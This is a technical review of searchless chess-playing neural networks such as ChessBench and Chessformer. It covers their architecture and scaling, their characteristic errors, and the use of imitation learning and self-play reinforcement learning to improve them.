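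Even if performance rose smoothly with depth, that wouldn't show that the layers carry out search steps, because ordinary chess patterns also build on each other. A network has to find which pieces attack which squares before it can recognise a pin, and recognise the pin before it can work out that the pinned piece is a poor defender. This takes several layers but doesn't require looking at future positions. The levelling off at 8 layers doesn't rule out search either, since the deeper networks were also narrower and may have lacked the capacity to use their extra layers.

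The value of depth also seems to depend on what the network has to predict. Ye and colleagues compared a cloned network with DiffuSearch, which they trained to predict the next few positions and moves along with the current move. It starts with these future tokens blanked out and fills them in over up to 20 rounds. The table shows how often each network, trained on 100,000 games, chose Stockfish's best move.

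| Layers | Cloning (%) | DiffuSearch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 35.4 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| 8 | 36.6 | 48.7 |
| 16 | 35.0 | 51.9 |

Cloning stopped improving at 4 layers, while DiffuSearch was still improving at 16. A network that predicts a whole line may benefit more from extra layers than one that predicts a single move. However, the deeper networks that Ye and colleagues tested also had more weights. DiffuSearch also runs its layers repeatedly for each move, which the ChessBench networks do not.

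### The convolutional baseline

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the positions from 1 million games. It solved 17.3% of the puzzles and matched Stockfish's best move 37.6% of the time, while the transformer solved 83.3% and matched the best move 63.0% of the time.

The baseline's result is not a fair measure of what convolutional networks can do. Leela's older convolutional network solves 82.1% of a larger puzzle set with its policy head alone. It has 195 million weights and a depth of 40, whereas the baseline had 8 layers. Leela's networks also get a separate yes-or-no input for each kind of piece. The baseline received the board as a single grid of numbers, so it first had to learn that numbers close in value can stand for different pieces.

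Ruoss and colleagues conclude only that a standard transformer seems to beat an equally standard convolutional network. They did little tuning and expect that a set-up closer to AlphaZero's or Leela's would do much better.

A good reason to prefer transformers for chess is that attention can connect distant squares in one layer, which leaves the other layers free for other work. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* explains that in Leela's convolutional networks, each square receives information only from adjacent squares at each step. Information about a bishop on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach a1, though the bishop may be able to get there in one move. Leela's first transformer, BT1, was about as strong as its best convolutional network with less than half the computation.

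### Chessformer's tokens and attention biases

Chessformer changes the standard transformer at the input, in the attention layers and at the output.

Chessformer's input consists of 64 tokens, one for each square. ChessBench has separate tokens for castling rights, move counts and so on, whereas Chessformer attaches this information to every square. Each token starts as 112 numbers, and 96 of them record which of the 12 kinds of piece, if any, stood on the square in the current position and in each of the previous seven. Unlike ChessBench, Chessformer also turns the board to face the player to move.

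Monroe and colleagues argue that ChessBench's layout suits chess badly. They say it uses rotary encodings, which weaken attention between tokens far apart in the row, such as those for a1 and h8. But Ruoss and colleagues report using learned encodings, which don't have this built-in effect. If that is right, the ChessBench networks still had to learn the geometry of the board from examples, but the encoding didn't make this harder.

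The second change, Geometric Attention Bias, builds that geometry into attention. (Leela's code calls it "smolgen".) Before softmax turns the attention scores into weights, the network adds a bias for each pair of squares:

score(*i*, *j*) = (**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ) / √*d* + *b*ᵢⱼ

Here **q**ᵢ is a list of *d* numbers computed from the token gathering information, **k**ⱼ is a similar list from the token it might draw on, and *b*ᵢⱼ is the bias. To produce the biases, the network compresses the whole board into 256 numbers, then uses them to compute 256 weights for each attention head. These weights set the mix of 256 templates, each a 64-by-64 grid with an entry for every pair of squares.

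Suppose two black pieces have the same dot product with the token for White's rook, but only one of them stands on the rook's file. If the bias adds 2 for squares on that file, the piece there gets e² (about 7.4) times as much weight as the other. In the earlier example of the rook and the pinned knight, the dot products give more weight to important pieces, and the biases give more weight to squares a rook's move away.

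The network generates new biases for each position, so it can weaken the links between distant squares when pawns block the board. Monroe and colleagues show one head whose biases cover many kinds of movement early in the game and mostly king moves near the end. Most of the pattern stays the same across positions, though. In a related network that predicts human moves, the biases for a given square had an average correlation of 0.77 between positions, compared with 0.23 for the dot products.

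Monroe and colleagues trained four small networks on the same Leela data to measure how much the biases help. The "absolute" network learns a list of numbers for each square and adds it to that square's token, much as ChessBench does. The "relative" network learns a fixed bias for each combination of horizontal and vertical distance, so it can give a knight's move its own value but can't adjust that value to the position.

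| Position encoding | Weights (millions) | Operations per pass (millions) | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.67 | 210 | 61.0 | 0 ± 18 |
| Relative | 3.67 | 210 | 63.2 | 40 ± 18 |
| Generated biases, smaller network | 2.51 | 131 | 61.5 | −4 ± 18 |
| Generated biases | 4.01 | 228 | 64.2 | 83 ± 18 |

Generated biases added 83 Elo over the absolute encoding, for about 9% more weights and computation. The smaller network with generated biases matched the network with the absolute encoding while using 62% as much computation. Fixed relative biases gave about half of the 83-point gain, so part of the benefit comes from giving the network information about how squares relate to each other. In networks trained to predict human moves, only the generated biases helped.

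### A separate score for every move

The third change is in how the network outputs a move. After the last layer, it computes two lists of numbers from each square's token, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. The score for d2–d4 is the scaled dot product of d2's first list and d4's second list. Doing this for every pair of squares gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores. Castling counts as a king move of two squares, and for pawn promotions the network adjusts the score for each piece the pawn could become.

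Monroe and colleagues claim that this output makes the network easier to interpret without weakening it, but they don't claim that it makes the network stronger. Their strength ablations vary only the position encoding, so they don't show how the new output or the new tokens affect strength.

Since one pass scores every move, choosing by policy is cheap.

| Network | How it chooses | Passes counted | Operations per move (billions) |
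|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | Policy | 1 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer | Value | 20 | 152 |
| ChessBench, 9 million weights | Value | 20 | 14.2 |
| ChessBench, 270 million weights | Value | 20 | 427 |

The largest ChessBench network needs 56 times as many operations to choose a move as Chessformer's policy head. It scores legal moves one at a time, which accounts for a factor of 20, and each pass takes 2.8 times as many operations. The factor of 20 assumes 20 legal moves, which Monroe and colleagues chose as a conservative figure. With 30, the ChessBench network would need about 640 billion operations.

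The factor of 56 therefore comes mostly from the training target, since a ChessBench network trained by behavioral cloning would also need only one pass. When both networks score every move, Chessformer uses about a third of the computation and still plays better.

### Better design or more weights?

Leela Chess Zero's successive transformers give some idea of how the effect of design compares with that of size. The project rates each transformer's policy head relative to T78, its strongest convolutional network. One of the transformers, BT4, is the same size as the Chessformer that Monroe and colleagues tested, and Miłosz and colleagues treat the two as matching.

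| Network | Weights (millions) | Operations per pass (billions) | Policy Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| T78 (convolutional) | 194.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | 105.5 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | 191.3 | 7.6 | +270 |

BT2 introduced the generated biases and gained 110 points over BT1, even though it was smaller. But it also had 15 layers instead of 12 and more attention heads, so the gain can't be attributed to the biases alone. BT4 was mainly a larger BT3, and nearly doubling the size added 91 points.

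*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) concludes that designing a network for chess can largely replace scale. Their earlier Chessformer used a different position encoding, with learned vectors for each pair of squares. In a network with 6 million weights, this encoding raised agreement with the teacher's moves by 1.8 percentage points over an absolute encoding, while doubling the network's size would have added about 1.5. This is good evidence for small networks, but Monroe and Chalmers did not run the comparison at 240 million weights, where a network might learn much of the same geometry without help.

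Chessformer's lead over ChessBench is even harder to attribute to any one cause, because the two differ in much more than design. Chessformer learned from Leela's self-play searches rather than Stockfish's scores for positions from human games, and its input includes earlier positions. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network processed about 15 billion positions, drawn from 500 million games, while ChessBench contains 530 million positions.

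Training Chessformer on ChessBench's labels, or a standard transformer on Leela's games, would separate these effects. The comparison of the four small networks comes closest to such a test, because they shared a teacher and a dataset. The 83-point gain in that comparison is the part of Chessformer's advantage that most clearly comes from architecture, though the gain could be larger or smaller in a full-sized network.

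### Could scale alone match the oracle?

Ruoss and colleagues became less optimistic about scaling between the two versions of their study. In the first, they wrote that all their scaling experiments pointed towards eventually closing the gap to Stockfish, although they couldn't be certain. In the current version, they suggest that closing it might require a better architecture, better optimisation or data augmentation instead of larger networks.

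The results lead to very different forecasts of how large a network would need to be to match the oracle. On the full dataset, each doubling of the number of weights reduced the share of failed puzzles by about 16%. If that continued, matching the oracle's failure rate of 0.2% would take 17 or 18 more doublings, or tens of trillions of weights. The forecast based on game ratings is much smaller. The last doubling added 40 Elo, and at that rate, closing the 412-point gap to the oracle would take about ten more, or a little under 300 billion weights. I wouldn't trust either figure, since both extend a trend from three networks far beyond the sizes tested and assume that 10 million games would still be enough data.

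Some of the gap would remain at any network size, because the repetition rule depends on earlier positions. Stockfish receives the moves of the game so far when it plays, but the ChessBench networks do not.

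## Where the networks err

The ChessBench networks' labels and inputs omit some information that matters in play, so even a network that reproduced every label would make certain mistakes. Other mistakes are miscalculations, where the network's estimate differs from a correct label. The networks also do worse in positions unlike those they trained on.

### Draws by repetition

The networks can't recognise a threefold repetition, because their input omits earlier positions. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had the program that plays the moves override the network's score for any move that would complete a threefold repetition, setting it to 50%. The program then chooses the draw only if no other move scores above 50%.

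This check covers only one ply, so a move keeps its high score even if it lets the opponent complete the repetition with their reply. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their networks still can't plan to avoid such draws.

The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained on ChessBench's best moves drew 41% of its bullet games and 35% of its blitz games on Lichess, but only 5% of its games against weakened versions of Stockfish. They attribute the high draw rates on Lichess to repetition, since Stockfish tracks earlier positions and can avoid repeating them. The figures include every kind of draw, so they don't show how many came from repetition.

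A network can avoid this problem if its input includes the game's history, as Leela's does. According to Miłosz and colleagues, Leela's input also includes flags for repetitions.

### Drifting in won positions

Because all forced mates get the same label, training does little to make the network favor quick ones. Ruoss and colleagues show a game in which their smallest network, playing White against a person with a blitz rating of 2145, could force mate in three moves with a knight check on h6. It played a knight check on d6 instead, which forced mate in five. The network scores the moves afresh on the next turn, with no record of the line it had started, and may switch to another. This lengthens the game and gives the network more chances to blunder.

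The LessWrong post *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* describes the same behaviour in endgames with a king and rook against a lone king, where the network can keep switching between winning lines without giving mate.

The workaround for these positions uses Stockfish when the network scores all of its top five moves above 99%. If Stockfish also scores all five above 99%, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest.

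Under the Lichess formula, 99% corresponds to about +1,250 centipawns, so the side to move is already winning easily when Stockfish starts choosing the moves. Stockfish can therefore turn a likely draw into a win, but it can't save a bad position. If only four moves score above 99%, the network still chooses the move.

A very different program trained on the same data has both faults. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes SOLIS, which was trained on 5 million ChessBench positions to represent each position as a list of numbers, with positions of similar win percentage close together. To choose a move, SOLIS searches a few plies ahead for moves that lead towards the region of winning positions. In one game against Stockfish, it reached a won endgame but allowed a draw by repetition.

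In another game, SOLIS drifted from a winning position to a draw. From move 50 onwards, it had a pawn one step from promotion, and its opponent had only a king and two pawns. SOLIS could have made a queen on any move. Instead it moved its rook and king back and forth, gave away a knight, and drew on move 87. It was searching three plies ahead, which is deep enough to include the promotion, but searching doesn't help it choose between winning moves if the evaluation gives them all nearly the same score.

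SOLIS has the same labels and input format as ChessBench but a different network design, so the faults most likely come from the data. According to the LessWrong post, they are minor because the moves that led to a position hardly ever change which move is best. This is a good defence of the input format but not of the merged mates, which affect every game in which the opponent doesn't resign.

### Tactical blunders

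In one of the losses to bots that the masters traced to a single tactical mistake, the largest network, playing Black, captured an undefended pawn on h3 with its bishop from c8. White replied by pushing a pawn from g3 to g4. This opened the path from White's queen on f3 to the bishop and blocked the bishop's retreat along the diagonal. The bishop had no safe square, and White took it on the next move. Black got two pawns for it and was eventually checkmated.

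The sequence takes four plies: the capture, the pawn push, any Black move, and White's capture of the bishop. Stockfish would almost certainly have found it in 50 milliseconds, so a label for this move would have shown the loss that the network's estimate missed. White had dozens of legal replies, and the one that won the bishop was a quiet pawn move.

In another game, the network strongly favoured giving up a rook for a knight and rated Black's position as better. Stockfish preferred a knight move and rated White's position as better, and the masters agreed with it. One move later the network's evaluation had reversed and matched Stockfish's. With exact values this could not happen. The network estimates each value separately, so it can rate a move highly and then rate the resulting position poorly. (It won this game anyway.)

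### Accuracy falls as mates get longer

Forced mates show how errors increase with the length of the calculation. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's released Chessformer on 20,000 Lichess positions for each mate length from one to four moves, and on 4,465 with a mate in exactly five. The network chose moves with its policy head alone. Any move that kept the forced mate counted as correct, and the network solved a puzzle only if its top choice was correct at every turn.

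The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how often the network gets the first move right. The estimate assumes that after a correct first move, a mate in five is about as hard as any other mate in four, and likewise for other lengths.

| Moves to mate | Plies | Puzzles solved (%) | First move correct, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
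| 4 | 7 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0 | 75.2 |

The network solves fewer mates as they get longer, and this seems to be mostly because the first move gets much harder to find. A longer mate also needs more correct moves in a row, but that explains little of the decline. If the network got 99.9% of moves right, it would still solve more than 99% of the mates in five.

Chessformer learned from the visit counts of Monte Carlo tree search rather than from Stockfish's scores, so the accuracy of the ChessBench networks may change differently with mate length. The size of the drop also depends on the puzzles and the scoring. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the same network on their own sample and found an accuracy of 77.6% for mates in four and 70.7% for mates in five. These figures don't show how far ahead the network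 looks, or whether it looks ahead at all, because longer mates may also involve less familiar patterns. Sandmann and colleagues found that a smaller Leela network ranks some winning moves first in its middle layers but no longer does so by the last layer.

The network missed only about 12 of the 20,000 mates in one. Lin and colleagues examined a position where White's queen on h3 could mate by capturing on h7. Chessformer gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8% and just ahead of a queen capture at 26.1%. Removing White's g2 pawn raised the probability of the mate to 91.7%. Switching off the part of the network that detects that pawn had nearly the same effect.

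The pawn protects the queen and helps to shelter White's king. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to these defensive roles and so became less sensitive to an immediate win. Their interventions do show that the pawn affected the network's choice, but a single position isn't enough to tell whether the same thing explains other missed mates.

### Fischer random chess

Fischer random chess, also called Chess960, uses the normal pieces and rules of movement but shuffles each side's back row at the start. Ruoss and colleagues entered their smallest network, with 9 million weights, in Fischer random games against bots on Lichess. Its rating was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary blitz.

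Lichess rates the variant separately, so the 515-point difference isn't an exact measure of lost strength. But a drop that large suggests that much of what the network learned depends on the usual arrangement of the pieces. The network also hadn't seen castling with the king and rooks starting on other squares. Ruoss and colleagues didn't test the larger networks this way.

### Tests outside the training data

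The action-value network is unsuitable for testing whether a network still follows the rules in strange positions, because its training includes only legal moves and its scores for illegal ones are arbitrary. When Ruoss and colleagues let it choose from all 1,968 moves, it picked a legal one in only 0.5% of test positions, compared with 99.5% for a network trained by behavioural cloning.

Mészáros and colleagues tested a cloned network with 270 million weights and ChessBench's design. They trained it on 525 million positions, after removing those that only pawn promotion can produce, and didn't restrict it to legal moves. The training run processed 2.6 billion examples, about a sixteenth as many as the main ChessBench runs, so their network was trained much less thoroughly.

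The network was tested on about 1,000 positions of each kind, and its moves were compared with those of Stockfish 17 searching to a depth of 20 plies. In the artificial "knights and rooks" positions, White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights, and Black has only a king.

| Test positions | Legal move (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | In Stockfish's top three (%) | In Stockfish's top ten (%) |
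|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 87.2 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 79.5 | 94.2 |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6 | 67.7 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| Games, extra pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Games, bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Fischer random starts | 96.5 | 22.7 | 52.2 | 88.8 |
| Other shuffled starts | 97.0 | 22.8 | 49.9 | 84.6 |
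| Knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 13.8 |

The network mostly followed the rules of chess even in unfamiliar positions. With a dozen knights on the board, nine in ten of its moves were legal. In the puzzles of the kinds removed from training, it made only four illegal moves, all of which moved a pinned piece and exposed its own king to check. Most of these puzzles had no pinned piece, but 342 positions did, so the network usually handled pins correctly.

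Good play carried over less consistently. The network fully solved 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones. In game positions with similar material, its agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell from 56% to about 30%. Some of that fall may be harmless, because a player with three queens often has many winning moves and the training labels don't favour the fastest.

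The top-ten figures for shuffled starting positions overstate the network's skill. There are at most 20 legal first moves, and Mészáros and colleagues count about 12 that players would seriously consider. A random choice among those 12 would fall in the top ten 83% of the time, so 88.8% is only slightly better than chance. The first-choice figure of 22.7% is better evidence of skill, since random choice would give about 8%.

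The network opened by pushing the queen's pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 Fischer random starting positions, as if the pieces behind those pawns were in their usual places. Stockfish chose one of these two moves in only 267 of them.

In the knights-and-rooks positions, the network's choices were close to random. With perhaps 70 legal moves, a randomly chosen move would be in Stockfish's top ten about 14% of the time.

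Mészáros and colleagues also tested their network in full games against the five weakest of Stockfish's 21 skill levels. In standard chess it scored 61% and came third of the six players. In Fischer random it scored 36% and came fifth. Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Fischer random games, so the network's trouble there isn't confined to the opening.

The most extreme test was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants. The network came last with 15%, winning 76 of its 500 games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. (Mészáros and colleagues give 76 as the number of wins with Black alone, but their results table shows it is the total.) About 96% of its moves were legal. It had some success with Black because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in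 normal chess too.

On Lichess, the network's ratings were 1550 in standard bullet, 1571 in Fischer random and 1178 in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that it lost little in Fischer random because people also rely on familiar openings. The evidence for this is weak because the ratings come from separate pools, and the average opponent was rated 1572 in bullet but 2041 in Fischer random. The tournament is the better comparison because the network faced the same opponents in both games, and it clearly played worse in Fischer random.

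### How a small average error loses a game

Suppose the errors in the network's estimates for two moves are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The chance that the network chooses the worse move then depends on the real difference between the two moves.

| Real difference (points) | Chance of choosing the worse move (%) | Average cost (points) |
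|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Small errors therefore matter most when the difference in value between moves is about the size of the errors. Even then, the network loses less than half a point per decision on average. These losses can add up over a long game, but they don't explain how a network loses a bishop in two moves.

To prefer a losing move to a sound one, the network has to make a rare, large error. Suppose 25 of 30 legal moves lose, and the network has a one in a thousand chance of overrating each of them by 60 points, enough to rank it first. These errors add only 0.05 points to the average error over all moves. But in a game of 40 moves, the network scores 1,000 losing moves, and the chance that it ranks at least one of them first is 63%. The program always plays the highest-scoring move, so it would play any losing move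 overrated this way. An engine that searched the replies would catch most of these errors.

Errors also accumulate in Chessformer's puzzle results, on a smaller scale. Miłosz and colleagues found that it chose a wrong move in only 3.0% of 231,739 puzzle positions but failed 6.2% of the puzzles, because a single wrong move fails a puzzle. If a game contained ten decisions this critical, the network would get at least one wrong about a quarter of the time. In 71% of the positions where it went wrong, the right move was its second choice.

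## Training beyond imitation

Chessformer and the ChessBench networks learned from programs that search, but they play without searching. Miłosz and colleagues point out two mismatches in this kind of training. The targets suit a player that searches, and the training positions come from games that the network would not have played. Adding more labels of the same kind would not fix either mismatch.

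### Moves that need a good follow-up

A Stockfish label estimates how good a move is if both sides then play about as well as Stockfish, but a searchless network has to find the later moves without search. Suppose a sacrifice wins by force, but any mistake in the next three moves loses, and the network finds each correct move 90% of the time. The network would then score 0.9³, or about 73%, with the sacrifice. A quiet move from which it would score 80% is the better choice, even though the labels rank the sacrifice first. Visit counts have the same problem, because they also rank moves for a player who can search at every later move.

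Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on people in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. They trained Leela's T82 network further on 256 million positions from Lichess games, with the players' ratings as an extra input. The resulting network predicts the moves of a player with a given rating and the score that player can expect. An assistant then replaced a few of a player's moves, either with Stockfish's choice or with the move that had the highest expected score for that player. In simulated games with few replacements, the second method did better at every skill level. In 600 games played by 20 people, it improved the results of weak and intermediate players and matched Stockfish's suggestions for strong ones.

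This mismatch seems to matter less for stronger players, so Stockfish's labels probably mislead a network of master strength less often than they would a beginner.

### Positions the teacher rarely reaches

Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformer only on games that an older network had played with search after that network's strength had levelled off. Such a player seldom leaves a bishop without a safe square, but a searchless network does so more often and then has to play on from positions that were rare in its training.

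*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the general problem. Suppose a learner disagrees with an expert in a fraction ε of the positions that the expert reaches. The learner's first mistake can lead to an unfamiliar position, after which it may go wrong at every remaining step. With a chance of ε at each step and up to *T* steps still to go, the expected number of mistakes can approach *T*²ε. If ε is 1% and *T* is 40, that limit is 16 mistakes, compared with ε*T*, or 0.4, if one mistake did not lead to others.

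In their experiments with a kart-racing game, a learner that copied a human driver kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps it trained on. The laps were all nearly the same, and none showed how to recover from an error. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program that could simulate the future exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of being right up against one, and the learner often got stuck there.

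The proposed remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's play. It then plays by itself while the expert labels each position it reaches with the move the expert would have made. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In a kart-racing test, the learner's kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds.

DAgger comes with a guarantee:

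learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + *u* · *T* · ε

(plus a small constant). ε is the error rate in the positions the learner itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong step can worsen the final result if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In kart racing *u* is small, since a good driver can steer back to the middle of the track. In chess a single wrong move can lose the game, because even Stockfish can't be relied on to save a position a rook down. DAgger can make a network better at playing on after a blunder, but that may not be enough to save the game.

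Later theory makes the *T*² warning look less severe. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss for ChessBench's cloned networks. With *n* complete demonstrations by an expert that always makes the same choice in the same position, it shows that

*D*² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / *n*

where *D* measures how far the learner's whole runs differ from the expert's, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The length of a run does not appear, so long games are not in themselves a reason for cloning to fail. The result does assume that one of those policies is the expert's. No network of ChessBench's size can reproduce Stockfish exactly.

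ChessBench doesn't quite fit either analysis, because its positions come from human games, not Stockfish's. People blunder often, and scoring every legal move also covers the positions reached after one more blunder. So the mismatch in positions is probably milder for ChessBench than for Leela.

Guo and colleagues used DAgger to train a network to play Atari games, with a tree search as the expert. The network trained on 200 games played by the search, then on three batches of 200 that it played itself while the search labelled each situation. It scored 215 in Breakout and 2,701 in Seaquest, compared with 175 and 2,273 for a network trained on 800 of the search's own games. In Enduro, doubling the number of games raised its score by 69 points and the other network's by only 23.

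Stockfish can label any position on demand, so the same remedy would be easy to apply to ChessBench. The closest method in chess is for language models and comes from *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In one version, the model plays against an engine, and an engine scores the legal moves in the positions that come up. These scores serve as rewards for the moves the model tries. If the model doesn't try the best move, the program removes the moves it tried from the list of permitted moves and prompts it again.

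DAgger corrects only the positions. Its labels are still the expert's moves, including any that the learner can't follow up.

### Learning from game results

Reinforcement learning on the network's own games deals with both mismatches, since the positions come from its own play and the target is the result it gets. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, was first trained to imitate human moves. Its developers then had it play against earlier versions of itself and made the moves from won games more likely. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the new network won about 80% of its games against the original.

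*Mastering Chinese Chess AI(Xiangqi) Without Search* (2024) did the same for a searchless Xiangqi player. Lin, Shu and Chen first trained a transformer to predict the moves of strong human players and of an alpha-beta program. The transformer won 65.1% of its games against an alpha-beta engine that ranks in the top 10% of human players. After reinforcement learning, it won 92.5%, and its rank among human players rose from the top 3% to the top 0.1%.

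Two details of the training strongly affected the results. When the network played only its latest version, instead of a varied pool of older ones, it reached 84.0%. When every move got its credit from the final result of the game, training collapsed and the network won only 10.2%. Many good and bad moves follow any given move, so the final result is a very noisy measure of that move. Lin, Shu and Chen got their 92.5% by calculating each move's credit only a limited number of moves ahead.

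### Self-play without search

Miłosz and colleagues cut it off after a single ply. They started with Leela's released Chessformer and had it play 1,024 games against itself at once, choosing moves from its policy head without search. At each step, the network made one move in every game, and the training program updated the weights once. The run took 2,000 steps and used about 2 million positions.

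They measure the quality of a move by its advantage, which in win percentages is

A(*s*,*a*) = [100 − V′(*s*′)] − V(*s*)

V(*s*) is the value head's estimate before the move. V′(*s*′) is the estimate for the opponent after the move, computed with a slowly changing average of the network's recent weights. If the move ends the game, the actual result replaces V′(*s*′). Suppose V(*s*) is 55%. If a sacrifice leaves the opponent with 30%, its advantage is 70 − 55 = +15, and training makes the sacrifice more likely. If a safe capture leaves the opponent with 48%, its advantage is 52 − 55 = −3, and training makes the capture less likely.

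With exact values, the best move would have an advantage of zero and every other move would have a negative advantage. A positive advantage means that the network's estimates before and after the move are inconsistent. The later estimate is usually better because it is a ply closer to the outcome, so the policy head can learn from the value head. Chessformer is about 90 Elo stronger when it scores the position after every legal move than when it uses its policy head, so the policy head has considerable room to improve.

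Reinforcement learning makes successful moves more likely, so the network tends to try the alternatives less often, and it can't be rewarded for a move it never tries. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the network for spreading probability over all the legal moves, even though most of them are bad in chess.

Miłosz and colleagues instead penalise the network for abandoning moves that the original Chessformer favoured:

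penalty = β · Σ π₀(*a*) log [π₀(*a*) / π(*a*)]

where π₀ is the original policy, π is the new one, and β, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It isn't symmetric. Suppose the original network gave two moves 60% and 40%, and training is pushing the second one towards zero.

| New probability of the second move | Forward KL (original policy first) | Reverse KL (new policy first) |
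|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 0.01% | 3.01 | 0.51 |

The forward penalty keeps growing, so it makes the network keep some probability on every promising move. The reverse penalty, which is common in training language models, never exceeds 0.51 here, so the network can put nearly all its probability on one move. Neither penalty helps the network find strong moves to which the original policy gave almost no probability.

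Miłosz and colleagues ran each variant with both a fixed and an adaptive amount of randomness in move choice. The adaptive amount shrinks once the value head predicts the result with high confidence. In one endgame, the original policy gave the only mating move a probability of 68.7% and a useless check 26.6%. The adaptive rule plays the mate every time, so the game ends without wasting further positions.

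### What self-play gained

The puzzle columns cover 100,000 ordinary puzzles and 20,000 rated 2400 or higher. Each Elo difference has a margin of about 8 points, and the last column comes from 1,000 games against the original network.

| Training | Randomness | Puzzles (%) | Hard puzzles (%) | Elo difference | Score against original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chessformer | – | 93.9 | 60.0 | 0 | – |
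| No penalty | Adaptive | 94.1 | 60.5 | +9.8 | 50.2 |
| No penalty | Fixed | 94.0 | 60.8 | −0.5 | 52.8 |
| Entropy bonus | Adaptive | 94.9 | 62.3 | −5.8 | 49.3 |
| Entropy bonus | Fixed | 94.0 | 60.5 | +6.6 | 51.2 |
| Reverse KL | Adaptive | 94.8 | 62.7 | +16.2 | 54.5 |
| Reverse KL | Fixed | 94.8 | 62.5 | +9.6 | 51.0 |
| Forward KL | Adaptive | 94.9 | 62.7 | +11.7 | 51.9 |
| Forward KL | Fixed | 94.7 | 62.2 | +16.6 | 52.0 |
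| Puzzle solutions only | – | 96.8 | 68.0 | −258.0 | 22.0 |

The forward penalty with adaptive randomness raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% and accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%. These gains are well outside the margins of error. The run with fixed randomness had the largest Elo gain, 16.6.

The Elo gains are much less certain, partly because the top figure is the best of many single runs. Elo ratings and scores against the original network also rank the networks differently. The network with no penalty and fixed randomness has practically the same rating as the original, yet it scored 52.8% against the original, more than the top-rated network did. Adding the forward penalty raised the rating by 17 points with fixed randomness, but by only 2 with adaptive randomness.

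The ratings also show no advantage for either direction of the penalty. The two directions differ in how the networks spread their probability. The next table gives each network's typical chance of playing the whole solution to a hard puzzle when it samples moves from its policy. It also gives the number of different four-ply openings that make up 95% of the network's play when the adaptive rule is on. The trained networks are the versions that used this rule in self-play.

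| Training | Chance of the whole solution (%) | Openings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Chessformer | 19.9 | 15,000 |
| No penalty | 1.0 | 1 |
| Entropy bonus | 10.3 | 4,100 |
| Reverse KL | 17.8 | 700 |
| Forward KL | 23.6 | 1,400 |

Without a penalty, the network ended up playing a single opening 99.9% of the time. This barely affected its rating, because the program always plays the top move in rated games, but the spread of its move choices affects what it can still learn. The forward penalty keeps more hard solutions available to learn from, though 2,000 steps are too few to tell whether they would make the network stronger in a longer run.

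### Which mistakes it corrected

The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions. Self-play with the forward penalty corrected 1,595 of these, or 23%. The chance of correcting a mistake depended heavily on the probability the original network had assigned to the right move.

| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 390 | 0 |
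| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4 |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | about 22 |
| Over 30% | 2,208 | about 41 |

In most of the mistakes that self-play corrected, the network had already ranked the right move second. Self-play corrected 29% of the mistakes where the right move was ranked second and 11% of those where it was third. It corrected none of the 186 where the right move was ranked sixth or lower. The wrong move had led by 6.5 percentage points in a typical corrected position, compared with 24 in the positions that stayed wrong.

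Miłosz and colleagues attribute this pattern to exploration, because the network has to try a move before it can learn that the move is good. Exploration is surely part of the explanation, but the test puzzles were not training positions, and any small change to a network's weights will flip close decisions more easily than clear ones. Random changes, though, would have lost about as many puzzles as they gained, and this network solved 1,405 new puzzles while failing 383 it had solved before.

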